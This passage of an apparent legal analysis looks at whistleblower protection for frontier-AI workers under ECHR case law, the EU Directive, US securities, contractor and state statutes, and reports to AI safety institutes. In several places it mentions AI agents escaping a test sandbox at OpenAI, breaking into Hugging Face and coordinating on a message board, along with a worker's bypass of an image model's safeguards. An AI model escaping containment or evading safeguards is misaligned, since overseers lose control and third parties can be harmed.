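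Moldova argued that Guja should have gone to his superiors and then to Parliament. The Court agreed that a worker should normally tell a superior or another competent authority first, and the public only as a last resort. But it found that Moldovan law gave him no procedure for reporting wrongdoing and no authority to approach except his superiors. The Prosecutor General had also known about the deputy speaker's letter for about six months without showing any sign of acting. The Court therefore thought that even going to a newspaper could be justified, and it ruled unanimously for Guja.

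The Court has used the same six tests since then, and no single one decides the case. It considers whether the worker had other channels, how strong the public interest in the information was, whether the information was authentic, how much harm the disclosure did, whether the worker acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was.

In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the Court applied these tests to an ordinary employment contract. Brigitte Heinisch was a geriatric nurse in a Berlin nursing home run by a company mostly owned by the city. For almost two years, she told managers that the home was understaffed and did not document care properly. Her lawyer then filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the company dismissed her without notice after a leaflet revealed the complaint.

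Heinisch won unanimously. The Court accepted that more internal complaints would probably have achieved nothing, and noted that German law had no specific mechanism for investigating a whistleblower's complaint and making the employer act. It did not hold the failed prosecution against her. However, it counted in her favour that she had gone to prosecutors before seeking publicity, so her case is weaker support for going to the press than Guja's. Unlike Catherine Coward, the nurse in Georgia, Heinisch had alleged a crime, but the Court relied heavily on the danger to patients and did not require her to prove the fraud.

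*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) is the most useful of the three cases for a worker who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In late 2012 he gave a journalist fourteen tax returns and two covering letters, which showed how multinational companies were using Luxembourg's tax rules. He lost his job, and Luxembourg's courts fined him 1,000 euros. A panel of the Strasbourg court ruled against him in 2021, but the court's Grand Chamber ruled for him in February 2023 by twelve votes to five (Voorhoof 2023, *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*).

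The tax arrangements were legal and part of PwC's normal business. The Court reasoned that Halet could not have stopped them by complaining to his managers, so he could go directly to someone outside the firm, including the media where necessary. It also confirmed that a worker may report lawful conduct if it is "reprehensible", though the public interest is usually stronger when the conduct is illegal.

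A frontier developer's staff could make the same argument about its normal business of training and releasing powerful models. The argument would help an employee who thinks her company should not build a certain model at all, because her manager is unlikely to abandon the company's main project. It would help the engineer less, because no company wants its models to escape and her manager could repair the sandbox. A court would probably expect her to tell him first. Luxembourg's government had also accepted Halet's decision to go to the press, so the judges decided this point without hearing a serious argument against it.

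The Court now weighs all the harm that a disclosure causes, to public interests as well as to the employer, so publishing instructions for getting around a model's safeguards would count heavily against a worker. The Court also valued Halet's documents partly because any taxpayer can understand a tax return. Few people can read the logs of a security test, although a journalist with expert help could explain them.

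Foegle (2023), in *New Wine in Old Bottles*, argued that the Court still does not give whistleblowers a safe route. The criticism seems fair, because Halet waited more than ten years after handing over the documents to learn that the law protected him, and six tests with no fixed order make it hard for a lawyer to tell the next worker whether the law would protect her.

### The EU's rule on public disclosure

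The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) gives workers more definite rules. Member states had to change their own laws to comply by December 2021, and they may protect workers more than the directive requires. Each state must designate authorities to receive reports, and workers may go to them directly. States must still encourage workers to report internally first when that could work and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the European Union (2019) justified this preference by saying that internal reports help resolve risks early. An authority that receives a report outside its remit must pass it to the right one.

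Article 15 of the Directive protects a worker who discloses a breach publicly in any of three situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, and an authority may take six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
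- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation, or that there is a "low prospect" of anyone dealing with the breach effectively. The Directive's examples are an authority that colludes with the wrongdoer and evidence that someone may destroy.

Three months can be too long to wait for an answer in AI. An engineer who reported the first escape at OpenAI would probably have read about the Hugging Face break-in before the three months ended. To be protected in telling the press sooner, she would have had to rely on imminent danger. That would be easier to show if, for example, an agent was about to copy a model's weights to the open internet, since nobody could reliably get them back.

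The Directive also protects workers who reveal trade secrets, even in public, if they meet its conditions and reasonably think the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. Wilson and colleagues would let AI workers in the United States give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect some public disclosures by AI workers, on conditions close to those in Article 15.

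The Directive's main limitation is that it covers only "breaches", meaning conduct that is unlawful under EU rules in listed areas, such as product safety or network security, or that defeats the purpose of those rules. Conduct that does neither falls outside the Directive, however dangerous it is, unless national law goes further.

### When no authority is competent

None of the three Strasbourg cases concerned AI, and no court has decided how these rules apply to a warning about a frontier model. The texts still give some guidance on whether the lack of a competent authority allows a worker to go to the press.

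In Britain, Parliament anticipated that there might be no prescribed person, but even then a worker who tells the press must reasonably fear that someone would conceal or destroy the evidence, meet one of the other conditions, or show that the failure is exceptionally serious. Her employer might also argue that no gap exists because a body already on the list, such as the Health and Safety Executive, covers the danger. The gap would help her more at the next stage. If she had told her manager and he had done nothing, her employer would struggle to name a better recipient than the newspaper.

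Guja's case more directly supports a worker with no regulator to approach, because the Court treated the lack of any outside authority or procedure as a reason for going to a newspaper. But the Court also relied on the Prosecutor General's failure to act, and Heinisch had complained to her managers many times. The worker should therefore still expect to tell her employer first, unless she can show that doing so would be useless or would expose her to retaliation.

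Under the Directive, a worker could argue that there is a "low prospect" of an effective response when no authority has power over the danger. That is a natural reading of the words, but Article 15 ties the low prospect to "the particular circumstances of the case", and an employer would say that this means a corrupt or conflicted authority, not a general gap in regulation. She would also have to identify a breach first. Where lawmakers have written no rules for a danger as well as appointing no regulator, she may have nothing that the Directive allows her to report. (The EU has since adopted rules for the most capable models, and its AI Office has opened a channel for reports about them.)

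## AI warnings sent to agencies with other missions, 2021–2026

American technology workers have rarely had an agency that oversaw the danger they wanted to report. Several have gone to an agency with another mission and described the danger as something it could act on, such as a lie to investors or a misleading product rating. This can bring a worker under a statute that would not otherwise cover her, but the agency will then investigate the lie or the rating, which may not be her main concern.

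### Frances Haugen and Facebook's investors

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in spring 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. On one slide, Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. No federal agency regulated how social networks chose what to show people, and no law prohibited companies from running an app that made teenagers unhappy.

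But Facebook was publicly traded, so her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. The lawyers compared the company's public statements with its internal research on subjects such as hate speech and teenage mental health, and argued that Facebook had misled investors. On this theory, the SEC had to decide whether the company had misdescribed its research and whether investors would have cared, but not whether Instagram had harmed anyone.

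Haugen also gave the documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them in September 2021, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee in October. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers disclosures to the SEC and Congress but not to the *Journal*. Under the reasoning in the Boeing auditors' case, Facebook could have fired her for talking to the newspaper if she had still been an employee.

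The SEC announced no case on Haugen's complaints in the next few years. Among the other recipients, dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in October 2023 over harm to young users, and the Senate passed a children's online safety bill in July 2024, but the House did not pass it. The SEC complaints seem to have given Haugen legal protection, while publicity produced most of the results.

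### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, similarly tried to reframe an AI warning. In December 2023 he found a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. By his account, Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. When he got no reply, he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general.

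In March Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes his complaint that the tool produced graphic and violent content alongside images of children. Violent pictures are mostly legal, so Jones concentrated on how Microsoft presented the tool. He wrote that the company offered it as suitable for everyone while knowing what it could produce. He asked for warnings and a more restrictive age rating.

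The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and said nothing more in public. Within days, CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts Jones had cited. Cortese and colleagues say Microsoft allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes. Both accounts may be true, since blocking a few prompts is a much smaller step than the ones Jones had requested.

The FTC was a sensible choice because it can act against deceptive marketing, but the Federal Trade Commission Act does not protect private workers from retaliation for writing to the agency. Section 1102.5 could have protected Jones's letter if he had worked in California and reasonably believed that the marketing was unlawful. His warning also concerned a finished product with an age rating, while the engineer worried about a weak sandbox has no such label to complain about because nobody is selling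 the model yet.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it built more powerful AI. His exit papers contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and barred anyone who signed from revealing that the promise existed. Departing employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

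Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the promise.

An ordinary whistleblower statute would have suited Kokotajlo's case poorly even if it had covered AI risks. Such statutes forbid employers from punishing workers for making a report, but OpenAI was threatening to take his shares because he would not promise to keep quiet later. According to Sayidali and colleagues, equity gives AI companies so much power over their staff because it is often a large part of their pay and, while a company is private, staff usually depend on sales organised by the company to turn their shares into money.

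### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of thirteen people who signed the open letter of June 2024, six of them anonymously. In a passage quoted in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, the signers wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient" because such protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

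The signers asked the companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks or threaten people's vested pay. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They wanted staff to be free to raise these concerns publicly too, provided they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after these processes had failed. That last request resembles the stepped model in British and European law, but it relies on the companies' promises instead of a statute.

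Of the recipients the signers had in mind for warnings, only the company's board clearly existed. Frontier AI had no regulator, and the letter did not name an independent organisation that might receive the warnings. The letter could not by itself create a competent recipient, but it did separate that need from the need for permission to speak, which a company could grant immediately.

OpenAI told TechTarget that it supported government regulation and that staff could already raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous hotline. Whistleblower lawyers disagreed about how well the law protected the signers. Stephen Kohn thought the public-policy exception should cover a developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact", even if no one had broken a law. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, saw little protection in federal law unless a worker could present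 her concern as something like securities fraud. Todd Jarrell, the West Virginia cable technician, lost his case even though he had reported an actual crime, which makes Kohn's view look optimistic.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The next attempt was a whistleblower complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts with its staff, which the *Washington Post* reported on 13 July 2024. The complaint did not depend on any claim about a dangerous model. According to the whistleblowers' letter, the agreements contained non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower rewards. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to review every such agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and have the company tell its staff about their right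 to report.

OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and that its reporting channels ran through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The SEC announced no penalty in the following year.

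Reporting to the SEC was still a clever use of an existing agency, because the whistleblowers could prove most of their case with the contracts alone, which SEC lawyers could evaluate without understanding neural networks.

### What Rule 21F-17 does

Their legal basis was Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It makes an exception for some information about the legal representation of a client. If an employee has contacted SEC staff about a possible violation, the rule also lets the staff talk to the employee without first asking the company's lawyers.

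A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the warning had stopped from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. They add that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

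The rule can apply to an unlisted AI company because it covers any "person". A federal court in New York rejected the argument that this wording exceeded the SEC's authority, according to the National Law Review. ACC Central Ohio, a chapter of an association of company lawyers, notes that the SEC has enforced the rule against several private companies. One of them, the energy firm Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 in 2023 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, much like the terms alleged at OpenAI.

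But the rule covers only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations. If the engineer has signed a strict nondisclosure agreement and discovers that her company told investors its test environments were secure when it knew they were not, she can report that to the SEC, and the company may not use the agreement to stop her. If the company told investors nothing false, the rule does not free her to describe the insecure test environments. It also does not stop the company from enforcing the agreement if she writes to CAISI, which would understand her report better than the SEC would.

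The SEC's powers have the same limits. It can punish a company for the contract or for misleading investors, and it can make the company correct its statements to them. But it cannot order a developer to repair a sandbox or withhold a model because the model is dangerous. A company could satisfy the SEC by accurately telling investors that the sandbox is weak, without repairing it.

### Laboratories with government contracts

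Federal contractor law gives AI workers an overlooked way to report a danger without having to call it fraud. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors, and section 4712 of Title 41 covers employees of most other agencies' contractors. Both protect workers who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", the same test that the Whistleblower Protection Act applies to civil servants.

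Section 4712 lists these recipients:

- A member of Congress, or a representative of a congressional committee.
- An inspector general.
- The GAO.
- A federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract or grant at the agency concerned.
- An authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency.
- A court or grand jury.
- A manager or other employee of the contractor with responsibility to investigate, discover or address misconduct.

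The engineer could therefore write to a member of Congress. Her own manager would also qualify as a recipient if his job included dealing with misconduct, and a state attorney general might qualify as law enforcement. A CAISI official would qualify only if he also managed the contract, and a reporter would not qualify. The official in charge of the contract cannot regulate the laboratory, but as a customer he may be able to demand fixes or stop buying.

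It is less clear whether the danger has to involve the government's contract. In section 4712, the words "related to a Federal contract" follow the reference to violations of law, and the natural reading is that they do not apply to danger. Section 4701 lists danger separately, without mentioning a contract. On that reading, an engineer at a company with a small federal contract could report a danger in a model the government never bought. Her employer would argue that Congress wrote these laws to protect public money and ask a court to require some connection to the contract. She has the better argument from the text, but the laws would not protect her if the court sided with her employer.

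Her employer must also be a contractor or subcontractor. In 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was with a separate company, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, so an engineer employed by another part of the group would have to show that her own employer qualified. The department also used an "other transaction agreement", a flexible instrument that lies outside most procurement law, and a court might or might not treat that as a contract under section 4701. A laboratory that sells its models to agencies through a cloud provider may come within the law more easily, as a subcontractor.

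The meaning of "public health or safety" is also unclear. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that public health might cover certain catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover others, such as an AI system's power to persuade people. The weak sandbox falls somewhere between these two kinds of risk.

If the law does cover her, the remedies are good. She has three years to complain of retaliation to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order the contractor to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. If the agency refuses, or has not decided within 210 days, she can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. No employment agreement can take these rights away.

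Section 4712's rules on proof also favour the worker. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections were not the reason and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In such a dispute, a worker under section 4712 can use the timing of her dismissal and her managers' knowledge of her report to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

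Section 4712 does not protect people who work for an intelligence agency's contractors when their report concerns the agency's activities or something they learned while serving it. An engineer who finds a danger while adapting a model for an intelligence agency would therefore have to seek protection elsewhere. The section also gives nobody a new right to disclose classified information.

### The contractors' bill of 2026

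Congress has come close to strengthening both statutes. The Senate passed S. 4631, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, on 21 May, and the House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. The two bills differed, and according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, the House bill did not cover contractors of the intelligence agencies.

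The July text in the Congressional Record (2026) would protect contractors themselves and former employees who reported before they left. It would also protect workers who refuse an order to break a law or rule related to a contract, and stop employers from using arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep these disputes out of court.

Current law bars a contractor from punishing a whistleblower just because a federal official asks it to, unless the request is a binding order within the official's authority. The House text would also remove that exception and let the agency propose discipline for the official. An AI company with large federal customers might find such a request hard to refuse, so the change would better protect its staff.

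The House text would also put danger in its own clause of section 4712, separate from the wording about contracts. This would help an engineer whose warning concerns a model the government did not buy. Her employer could still argue that the danger must relate to a contract or grant by quoting Representative Eric Burlison, who opened the House debate by describing a danger "related to a contract or grant". The list of who can receive warnings would still exclude the press and include no AI body.

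On 2 December 2026 the House passed the Senate's bill with amendments, which sent it back to the Senate, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026). The bill will lapse unless the Senate agrees to the House's changes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The FTC opens an investigation

Two and a half years after Jones wrote to it, the FTC was asking AI companies about safety itself. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It had opened the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026),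 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC's authority may fit the engineer's concern better than the SEC's, because the FTC can act against "unfair" practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits do not outweigh the injury. This test does not require a false statement, and it covers harm that has not happened yet. The FTC has long applied it to companies that protect customers' data poorly. An engineer could argue that running capable hacking agents in a poorly secured sandbox is likely to injure the customers of any company the agents break into.

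The company would reply that those people are not its consumers, and that Congress gave the FTC no authority to supervise AI research. The argument for FTC authority is untested, but if it succeeded, the agency's remedies would be useful. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models built with users' photos, after accusing the company of deceiving those users. Such orders usually follow a long investigation, so they are little use against an escape that may happen next week.

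The investigation gives the FTC a reason to read her letter, but it gives her no new protection for sending it. She would still depend on her state's law, though in California the FTC's broad test for unfairness would make it easier to defend a belief that the practice was illegal. She should check that law before writing, because the FTC's interest could easily lead her to think that federal law will protect her.

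### What a stock listing adds

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to Fortune. Section 806 applies to a company only once the registration of its shares takes effect and it has to report to the SEC.

For the staff of a newly listed laboratory, the main gain is protection when they report fraud to their own managers. Before the listing, they have only Dodd-Frank, which does not protect employees who report only internally, as in Paul Somers's case. After the listing, section 806 protects those internal reports. The board's audit committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting and auditing, but the law does not require one for other concerns.

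A stock market listing also gives an employee more to report. Private companies can mislead their investors too, but a listed company must publish regular reports about its business and risks, which she can compare with what she sees at work. Section 806 covers violations of SEC rules as well as fraud. One SEC rule requires a listed company to disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. If thieves copied a listed laboratory's model weights and managers agreed to keep the theft secret, an employee could report a probable violation without having to show that the stolen model was dangerous.

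She may also depend less on her employer for money. Once an initial ban on sales ends, staff can usually sell their shares on the open market. A company could still threaten to withhold unvested shares, but it would lose some of the power over equity that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

Section 806 has the limits of any law about investors. Listing shares on an exchange does not add anyone to its list of recipients, and it does not cover a danger that the company has described honestly, as securities law encourages companies to do. A laboratory preparing to sell shares has good reason to warn buyers that its models might escape control or help someone build a weapon, since the warning protects it from lawsuits if either happens. The more frankly it describes a danger, the harder it is for an engineer who sees that danger to argue that anyone misled investors, and she may have no securities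 violation to report.

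## AI safety institutes as recipients, 2023–2026

The SEC and the FTC can punish a company, but they seldom have to judge whether a sandbox is secure. Staff at CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain test frontier models and would quickly understand an engineer's warning about a sandbox, but neither institute can punish a developer or order it to do anything. Older whistleblower laws were written before either institute existed, so a worker who wants to report to one has to check whether their wording covers it.

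### Testing by consent

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Both institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and research better testing methods.

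The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June but stayed within NIST, according to NIST (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed institute "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

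The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, so it has no powers of its own to demand access to a model or fine a company. Like CAISI, it tests models under voluntary agreements.

Companies were slow to agree to give the institutes access to models before release, and they can stop cooperating without breaking any law. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the British institute anything close to such access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials evaluate new models before release, with CAISI coordinating the work, according to the Washington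 Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### CAISI's position in 2026

President Trump's executive orders of 2026 gave CAISI no power over developers. One of them, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models. The order does not mention CAISI and gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and NIST's director has only a consulting role. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

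The scheme would probably not have caught the escape at OpenAI. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests. An employee could have told the government about the danger much earlier, but the order makes no provision for such reports. It calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules to protect the developers' models, but not to protect the name of a worker who reports a danger.

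Employees may not know what their company has agreed to under the White House framework for testing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would show the framework's details only to selected companies. The White House finalised the framework that month without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An employee who did learn of a broken promise would still have trouble calling it a violation of law, because the framework is voluntary.

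CAISI was also losing leaders. One director lost his job within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director took over as acting head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It also said the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

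In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. Trump had also just announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). On 29 September he had signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order probably explains CAISI's latest official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

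Congress might give the centre a firmer legal basis, but the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would expressly deny it regulatory or enforcement authority.

### Is CAISI a "regulatory or law enforcement agency"?

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, read in its ordinary meaning, does not cover reports to CAISI, which writes voluntary guidelines and runs tests.

A worker's lawyer could answer that the relevant agency is the whole Commerce Department. Section 806 is in the federal criminal code, which generally defines "agency" to include any department, and the Commerce Department regulates exports and employs agents to investigate violations. This argument is untested and has a serious weakness, because the definition does not apply if the context calls for a narrower meaning. In the Boeing auditors' case, the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had chosen recipients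 with the capacity or authority to act, and CAISI's testers have no authority over fraud.

A worker who also sent the letter to the SEC or a member of Congress would be protected for that copy, but her employer could say it fired her for the copy she sent to CAISI, much as Boeing fired its auditors for going to the press. A worker who depends on section 806 would do better to write to the SEC or Congress and suggest that they consult CAISI.

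The statutes for federal contractors are hardly more useful. They protect a report to a federal employee who oversees the contract at the agency concerned. A testing agreement with CAISI is probably not the kind of contract Congress meant, since the government buys nothing under it, so the CAISI official who manages it would probably not qualify. The statutes also protect reports to inspectors general. The Commerce Department's inspector general could receive a report of danger from a contractor's employee and ask CAISI's experts about it.

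### CAISI under California and New York law

The plain wording of California's section 1102.5 covers reports to CAISI, since it refers to "a government or law enforcement agency". Another part of the section supports that reading by treating a public employee's report to her own employer as a report to a government agency, whatever work the employer does. That would include a city library, so it would be odd to exclude a federal testing centre. This is an inference from the text, and courts have not tested it on CAISI.

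The engineer would still have to reasonably believe that she was reporting something illegal. The separate protection for giving information to a public body conducting an "inquiry" has the same requirement. If CAISI's testers asked her about the sandbox during an evaluation and she answered frankly, section 1102.5 would not protect her unless her answer disclosed something she reasonably believed was illegal.

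New York's law has the clearest text, because its definition of "public body" plainly includes CAISI. The definition is so broad that it would probably still cover officials who move to the White House.

In either state she should be careful about how much technical detail she sends, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not protect her if she reveals trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law.

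### The British institute and the prescribed list

A worker at Google DeepMind in London would look first at the list of prescribed persons, which did not include the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government added several recipients in June 2026, so before she reports, she should check who is on the current list and which subjects each entry covers. An entry that covered only cybersecurity, for example, might not help someone worried about biological weapons.

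Being part of a government department does not make the institute a permitted recipient. The Employment Rights Act has a separate rule for reports to ministers, but it covers only people whose employer is an individual appointed by a minister or a body with members appointed by ministers. This includes staff at many public bodies but not at private developers.

Unless the institute is listed for the right subject, the engineer has to meet the same conditions as for telling a newspaper. If she had told her manager about the sandbox and he had let the tests continue, the main dispute would probably be over whether going to the institute was reasonable. She has a good case that it was, because the institute's staff can understand the logs. They are also civil servants with duties of confidentiality, so her employer would struggle to show that telling them did much harm.

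A tester who finds that a model helps people make biological weapons could probably report this to the institute without telling her manager first, because a tribunal would probably accept that the danger was exceptionally serious and that government experts were a reasonable choice of recipient.

A report to the institute that meets these conditions is a protected disclosure, and the Act voids any term in a confidentiality agreement that would stop a worker from making it.

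The institute's existence could also hurt a worker who goes to the press. Her employer could argue before a British tribunal that she should have gone to the government's experts first, and could make the same argument under the European Court of Human Rights' test of whether other channels were available. She could reply that the institute cannot make a developer do anything. That reply is strong if she wanted someone to stop a test, but weaker if she mainly wanted someone to check whether she was right.

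### The institutes under each law

This table assumes the worker meets each law's other conditions. "Text" means the law's wording largely settles the point, and "inference" means the answer depends on interpretation. No court is known to have ruled on a report to either institute under any of these laws.

| Law | Report to CAISI | Report to the AI Security Institute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal employees) | Protected | Protected, unless secrecy rules apply | Text |
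| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Probably not protected | Not protected | Inference for CAISI; text for the British institute, which is not federal |
| Dodd-Frank | Not protected without a report to the SEC | Not protected without a report to the SEC | Text |
| Federal contractor statutes | Protected only if the official oversees the contract | Not protected | Text; inference on whether a testing agreement is a contract |
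| California, section 1102.5 | Probably protected, if she reports illegality | Doubtful | Inference |
| New York, section 740 | Protected | Not protected | Text, which covers federal, state and local bodies |
| British law | Same conditions as for the press | Same conditions as for the press, unless listed | Text |
| EU directive | No clear category | No clear category | Inference |

California law does not specify whether a foreign government's office can be a "government agency". An employer would argue that the legislature meant only American agencies, since the section concerns violations of federal, state and local law. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore not be protected if she reports to the British institute, even though it has more money and staff.

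The EU directive protects internal reports, reports to designated authorities, and public disclosures. A private letter from a worker in Paris to the British institute does not fit any of these categories. In an emergency that involved a breach of EU law, she might have better protection if she published her warning than if she sent it privately to the institute.

### Finding someone to write to

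An engineer who wants to contact CAISI will find little guidance on how to do it. In late November 2026, NIST's page for the centre listed a contact for media inquiries but none for employees of AI companies. It described the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" for testing and research, which means it deals with companies, and included no promise to keep an individual's name secret. The British institute does not present itself as a place for employees' complaints either. Its public work is mainly testing, research and grants for outside researchers.

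A whistleblower can still write to a named official at CAISI, but with less assurance of confidentiality than at the SEC, which generally has to protect whistleblowers' identities. Anyone can request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Act's privacy exemption should usually let the centre remove her name. The Act's exemption for confidential sources applies only to law enforcement records, which CAISI does not normally create. Even with her name removed, her letter might identify her if it described a test that only six people worked on.

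In the United States, a company's information has firmer protection than the whistleblower, because federal employees can face criminal charges for revealing trade secrets without authority. In Britain, data protection law and the general law of confidence would give the whistleblower some protection. A published promise about who will read the report and whether anyone will mention it to the employer would be more useful than either of these.

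### Should an institute take complaints?

The main reason to report to an institute is that its staff can check a technical warning. If a tester says her company's model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, the institute may have tested the same model and can compare her account with its own results. If it still has access, it can repeat a test. It can also ask the company about the problem without making the dangerous details public, and pass the matter to agencies that do have legal powers.

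Employees can also tell an institute about things that voluntary testing does not cover. A developer chooses which models to submit, and it may have no reason to show the government a badly run internal test. Testing the finished model, for example, would not necessarily have revealed the agents' message board at OpenAI.

The usual objection to institutes taking complaints is that companies would cooperate with them less. Engineers can now explain a model's weaknesses to government testers partly because nobody expects a penalty to follow. If the same testers also received accusations against the company, its lawyers might join every call and limit access to what its testing agreement required. The institute could then lose information about many models while gaining only a handful of reports.

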